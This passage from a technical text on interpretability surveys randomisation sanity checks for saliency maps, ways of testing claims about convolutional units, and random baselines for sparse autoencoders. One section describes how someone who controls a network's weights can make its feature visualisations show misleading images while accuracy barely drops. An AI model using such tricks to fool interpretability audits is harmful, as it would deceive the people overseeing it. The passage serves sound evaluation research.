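Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test by smoothing the maps, reversing the order of randomisation, and replacing the similarity measure. Their results show how much each objection to the test matters.

#### Smoothing the maps

The smoothed test averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does for the gradient, before comparing networks. On ImageNet photographs, smoothing considerably raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods, so they looked less sensitive than before, but it hardly changed the SSIM of guided backpropagation.

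Averaging 50 maps reduced the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. Noise had therefore exaggerated the differences between methods, as Binder and colleagues argued, but about nine-tenths of the gap remained. Averaging may not have removed all the noise, so noise could account for somewhat more than a tenth of the original gap.

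#### Starting from the bottom

Binder and colleagues suggested randomising the layers from the input towards the output, because this destroys the strong activations that would otherwise survive. When Hedström and colleagues tried this, every method's maps changed faster, including those of guided backpropagation. Methods that had seemed almost insensitive to the weights now showed sensitivity to them, although the ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

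For guided backpropagation, this result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the corrected findings of 2018 already showed that its maps are sensitive to the lower layers. Randomising from the bottom up can confirm that sensitivity, but it can't show whether a map depends on the last layer or on a particular unit's filter, because the layers below are already random when the test reaches them.

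#### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

The third version, called the efficient test, makes only two maps, one from the trained network and one from a completely random network. It sorts the values of each map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy,

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative increase, (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more complex when the network is random, because the network's output becomes less certain.

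By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the conclusion in 2018. A four-pixel example suggests why:

| | Trained network | Random network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean map that fills up | (0, 0, 0, 4) | (1, 2, 3, 4) | 1.47 |
| Noisy map that changes everywhere | (3, −1, 2, −2) | (−2, 3, −1, 2) | 0 |

The second map scores zero even though every pixel has changed, because it contains the same values in a different order. Guided backpropagation resembles the first row, because a random network fills in the blank background. A higher score on the efficient test therefore reflects a real effect of training, but that effect tells a viewer little about why the network chose a class or how one filter differs from another.

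Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give stable results after slight changes to the images or weights and different results after drastic ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on the network, dataset and set of methods. The two new versions usually did better, scoring between 0.53 and 0.74, but no version was reliable enough to be the only basis for choosing a method. In the efficient test, no method consistently ranked first, and a control that produced random maps did not always rank last.

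### What a fail, a partial fail and a pass support

Both sides of the debate agree that a map must depend on a network's weights to explain what the network has learned, but that this dependence is not enough to make it a good explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. Yona and Greenfeld suggest that the requirement may even be too weak to separate the existing methods. A map can depend on the weights without a large change in a particular similarity score when they are randomised.

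| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fail: the map stays the same | The map is no evidence of what the randomised layers had learned | Whether it depends on other layers, or would change on other images |
| Partial fail: some features of the map change | Only the features that change can be evidence of learning | Whether those features concern the chosen class or unit |
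| Pass: the map changes substantially | The map depends on the weights | Whether it marks the pixels that the network relies on |

A failed test is stronger evidence against a map when the randomised layers are the ones the map is supposed to explain, such as the last layer for a class map. A map may be correct even if it stays the same after someone randomises a single layer that a skip connection bypasses. Checking how much the network's output changed helps show whether the method is at fault.

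Guided backpropagation partly fails on this scale, which explains why the literature describes it in contradictory ways. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as failing both the parameter and the data randomisation tests, but warns that such results depend on the implementation, architecture and dataset. The survey relies on the 2018 results, in which the map kept its recognisable outline. Hedström and colleagues say that all the methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, pass if the map only has to change to some degree.

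A method can pass easily if its map for the random network is empty. *GeoXplain* (2026), which describes a tool for explaining a weather model, reports that the tool's maps became almost constant once the whole model was random. The paper treats this as a necessary check that doesn't establish scientific validity. Gupta and Arora's *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduced competition for pixels, and its maps became almost blank when only the final softmax layer was random. This shows that the method responds to that layer, but not that the pixels left in the trained network's map are the right ones.

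The most relevant randomisation test for a picture of a convolutional unit randomises only that unit's own filter, and the picture passes if it changes. Even after a pass, showing that the unit detects wheels would require evidence that wheels activate it and other patterns don't.

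## Checking a claim about a unit by other means

Suppose a researcher claims that a filter detects wheels because ten guided pictures for it all show wheels, and the pictures change when random weights replace the filter's own. The filter could still respond to any round object, to the shadow under a car, or only to car wheels seen from the side. Four further checks help test the claim, and none needs a backward pass. The table lists them from least to most work.

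| Check | What would support the claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the top patches | People who haven't heard the claim describe them as wheels | They describe something else, such as cars |
| Look at patches with middling activation | Most of them show wheels | Most of them show other things |
| Edit images and record the response | Covering a wheel lowers the response, and adding one raises it | A plate works as well as a wheel |
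| Remove the filter from the network | Scores for cars and bicycles fall more than other scores | Not much, since other filters may also detect wheels |

### Top patches and synthesised images

The researcher already has the top patches, because making the guided pictures required them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a human study of large vision models, separately tests whether viewers of such images know where a feature is and what it is. For the first test, it scores their clicks on an image, and a click scores above 0.5 if the feature's activation at that point is above its average. For the second, it asks for a short description, which a program compares with nine images. A guided picture can help mainly with locating a feature, but a claim such as "this filter detects wheels" is about what the feature is.

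In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much people learn from example images alone. Participants saw images that activated a channel of an Inception V1 network very strongly or very weakly, and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The examples were either photographs or synthesised images, which a program makes by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise or lower the channel's activation.

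| Examples shown | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strong | 73% | 65% |

Participants who saw no examples scored only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Experts did no better than laypeople. Participants tended to do better when they saw weak examples next to the strong ones, so a row of the filter's weakest patches is useful extra evidence that takes little work to add. The experiments were small, with 10 and 23 participants, and the new photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

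Some units are hard to interpret with any kind of example. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that larger models and datasets did not make units easier to interpret. Units that fire rarely were no easier to interpret than others, so a filter that responds to few images doesn't necessarily detect a feature people can name.

#### How a synthesised image can mislead

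Synthesised images seem to have one advantage over photographs, which is that they should contain only what drives the unit. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who can modify a network can make them show almost anything. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. They then combined the three into a new unit A:

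B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C,

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a synthesised image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthesised image shows a doughnut. When the group did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, the network's accuracy only fell from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a second method, they made all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same image, without any loss of accuracy.

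Both tricks require access to the weights, so they matter most to an auditor who didn't train the network. But Geirhos and colleagues found a problem in an unmodified Inception V1 too. They synthesised an image for each class and compared the activations it caused with those caused by photographs. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the activations for photographs of a class were about as different from those for that class's synthesised image as from those for photographs of other classes. They recommend using synthesised images to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other evidence.

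They also proved, more generally, that knowing exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest values isn't enough to reliably predict its response to other inputs, because another network can have the same extremes and behave differently everywhere else. The same reasoning applies to a row of top patches.

### Patches at middling activation

Suppose 10,000 of a million patches activate the filter. Wheels appear in 90 per cent of the 1,000 that activate it most strongly, but in 30 per cent of the other 9,000. All of the top ten patches may show wheels, yet only 36 per cent of the patches that activate the filter do (0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30). The researcher can estimate this figure by labelling about 50 patches from each group and weighting the results by group size.

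The other 64 per cent may show round objects of all kinds, or something unrelated that the filter also detects. Borowski and colleagues note that looking only at extremes can miss both, because an image that reaches 70 per cent of the maximum activation may contain a feature that the top images don't, and some units respond strongly to several different concepts.

#### Scoring a description

Labelled patches make it possible to score a description, but the choice of score matters. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that most published scores compare the same two lists, one of the unit's activation for each input and one of whether each input fits the description. Suppose a filter fires on exactly the 20 wheels in a set of 1,000 patches. Ten of the wheels are car wheels, and the set contains 50 round objects, including the wheels.

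| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car wheel | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Wheel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round object | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.97 |

Recall is the share of activating patches that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting patches that activate the filter. Overlap, also called intersection over union, is the number of patches that do both divided by the number that do at least one. Accuracy is the share of all patches that do both or neither.

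Checking only whether the top patches show wheels measures recall, which doesn't penalise a description for being too broad, so "round object" gets a perfect score. Precision gives "car wheel" a perfect score because it doesn't penalise descriptions that are too narrow. Accuracy is high for all three descriptions because most patches neither fit the description nor activate the filter.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these faults into two sanity checks. The missing labels test removes a random half of a correct description's labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. The group required a drop of more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units, both in real networks and in simulations. The table shows the share of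 units in real vision and language networks for which the score dropped:

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
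| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

Of the 18 measures, only five passed: overlap, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly. In a further test on units with a known function, such as class outputs, correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones. It scored 0.88 on average, where 1 is perfect, while recall scored 0.67.

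These results also affect how to read the human studies. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen activating input above a randomly chosen non-activating one, and participants made a similar comparison when they chose between two photographs. Someone who believed that the channel detected round objects would choose as well as someone who correctly believed that it detected wheels, unless the photograph that activated the channel weakly also contained something round. An accuracy of 92 per cent therefore shows that people could tell the extremes apart, but they may not have identified the exact feature.

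The last row of the table shows that adding more high-activation inputs to the sample spoils even a good measure, but a random sample contains very few wheels. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, solve this with importance sampling, which picks informative inputs more often and gives each of them less weight to compensate. This cut the cost of human ratings about thirtyfold compared with uniform sampling.

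### Editing the image

Wheels usually appear with tarmac, bumpers and shadows, so patches alone can't show which of these the filter responds to. Editing can separate them. The researcher covers the wheel in a photograph and records how much the response falls, then covers an area of the same size elsewhere in the unit's receptive field for comparison. The reverse edit pastes a wheel into a photograph without one and compares it with other pasted objects. The results might look like this:

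| Image | Response |
|---|---|
| Car, unedited | 8 |
| Car, wheel covered | 2 |
| Car, bumper covered | 7.5 |
| Empty road | 0.5 |
| Empty road with a wheel | 6 |
| Empty road with a plate | 5.5 |

The first three rows support the claim, because the response depends on the wheel and hardly at all on the bumper. But the last row suggests that "round object" is a better description. Covering the wheel would not have shown this by itself, because a filter for round objects also loses its response when the wheel disappears. The edits need repeating on many photographs and with different fill colours, because a covered square or a pasted object creates edges of its own.

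Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can predict such results from example images. They made two versions of a photograph, covering a square where it lowered a channel's activation as much as possible in one and as little as possible in the other. Participants recruited online then chose the version that activated the channel more.

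| Help available | Correct |
|---|---|
| No examples | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone, blurred or mixed with synthesised images | 66–67% |
| No viewer: choose the version with the less varied area covered | 63% |

In the blurred photographs, only the most important part was sharp. They are the study's closest match to guided pictures, which are also supposed to show which part of a patch matters, and they helped no more than ordinary photographs. The study didn't include guided pictures, but it gives little reason to predict an edit's effect from a picture when a forward pass can measure it directly.

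The same task could test guided maps without human viewers. A program would add up the map's absolute values under each of the two squares and predict that covering the square with the larger total lowers the activation more. A map that only redraws edges would tend to have the larger total under the more varied square, so its predictions could beat chance even if it contained nothing specific to the unit. The trained network's map would therefore have to predict better than both the simple rule in the last row and the map from a random network, on the same images.

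### Removing the filter

Ablation sets a filter's whole channel to zero and measures how the network's output changes. In the four-pixel network from the start, the class score was 2 × 4 − 1 × 3 = 5. Removing the first channel lowers the score to −3 and removing the second raises it to 8, so the first channel supported the class and the second counted against it.

Removing the filter shows what the network uses it for, while the other checks show what activates it. If the filter detects wheels and the classifier relies on it, removing it should lower the scores for cars and bicycles more than those for cats. A fair comparison also measures the effect of removing other filters in the same layer, since any removal disturbs the layers above. Setting the filter's output to its average value instead of zero reduces this disturbance if the filter is active in most images.

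A small effect doesn't refute the claim, because several filters may detect wheels and the others may compensate when one is removed. The network may also depend little on the filter even though it detects wheels. Borowski and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues as suggesting that units with easily understood features are less important to a network. A convincing picture of a wheel detector is therefore no evidence that the network depends on that filter.

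### Random baselines for newer tools

Sparse autoencoders need random baselines for the same reason guided pictures do. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found similar scores for trained and random language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A control that replaced the input words' representations with random noise scored much lower. However, features from random models mostly fired on a single word or part of a word, while those from trained models became more abstract in later layers. In a forum thread about the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reply argues that single-word features are the easiest to explain automatically, which would account for the similar scores. The thread also quotes a 2023 baseline from Anthropic, whose researchers found many single-word features in a random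 model but could not make much sense of the others. A random baseline can thus show that a score misses differences between trained and random features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after full training. They also matched fully trained ones at making targeted changes to the model's answers, but those with completely fixed random directions did worse, at 0.57 to 0.62 compared with 0.72 to 0.74. How much freedom the baseline has therefore affects the conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general test for any such tool, which compares an explanation's score with scores from many randomised networks.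 The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 19 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/20, the same as in the odd-one-out test with 19 random pictures.
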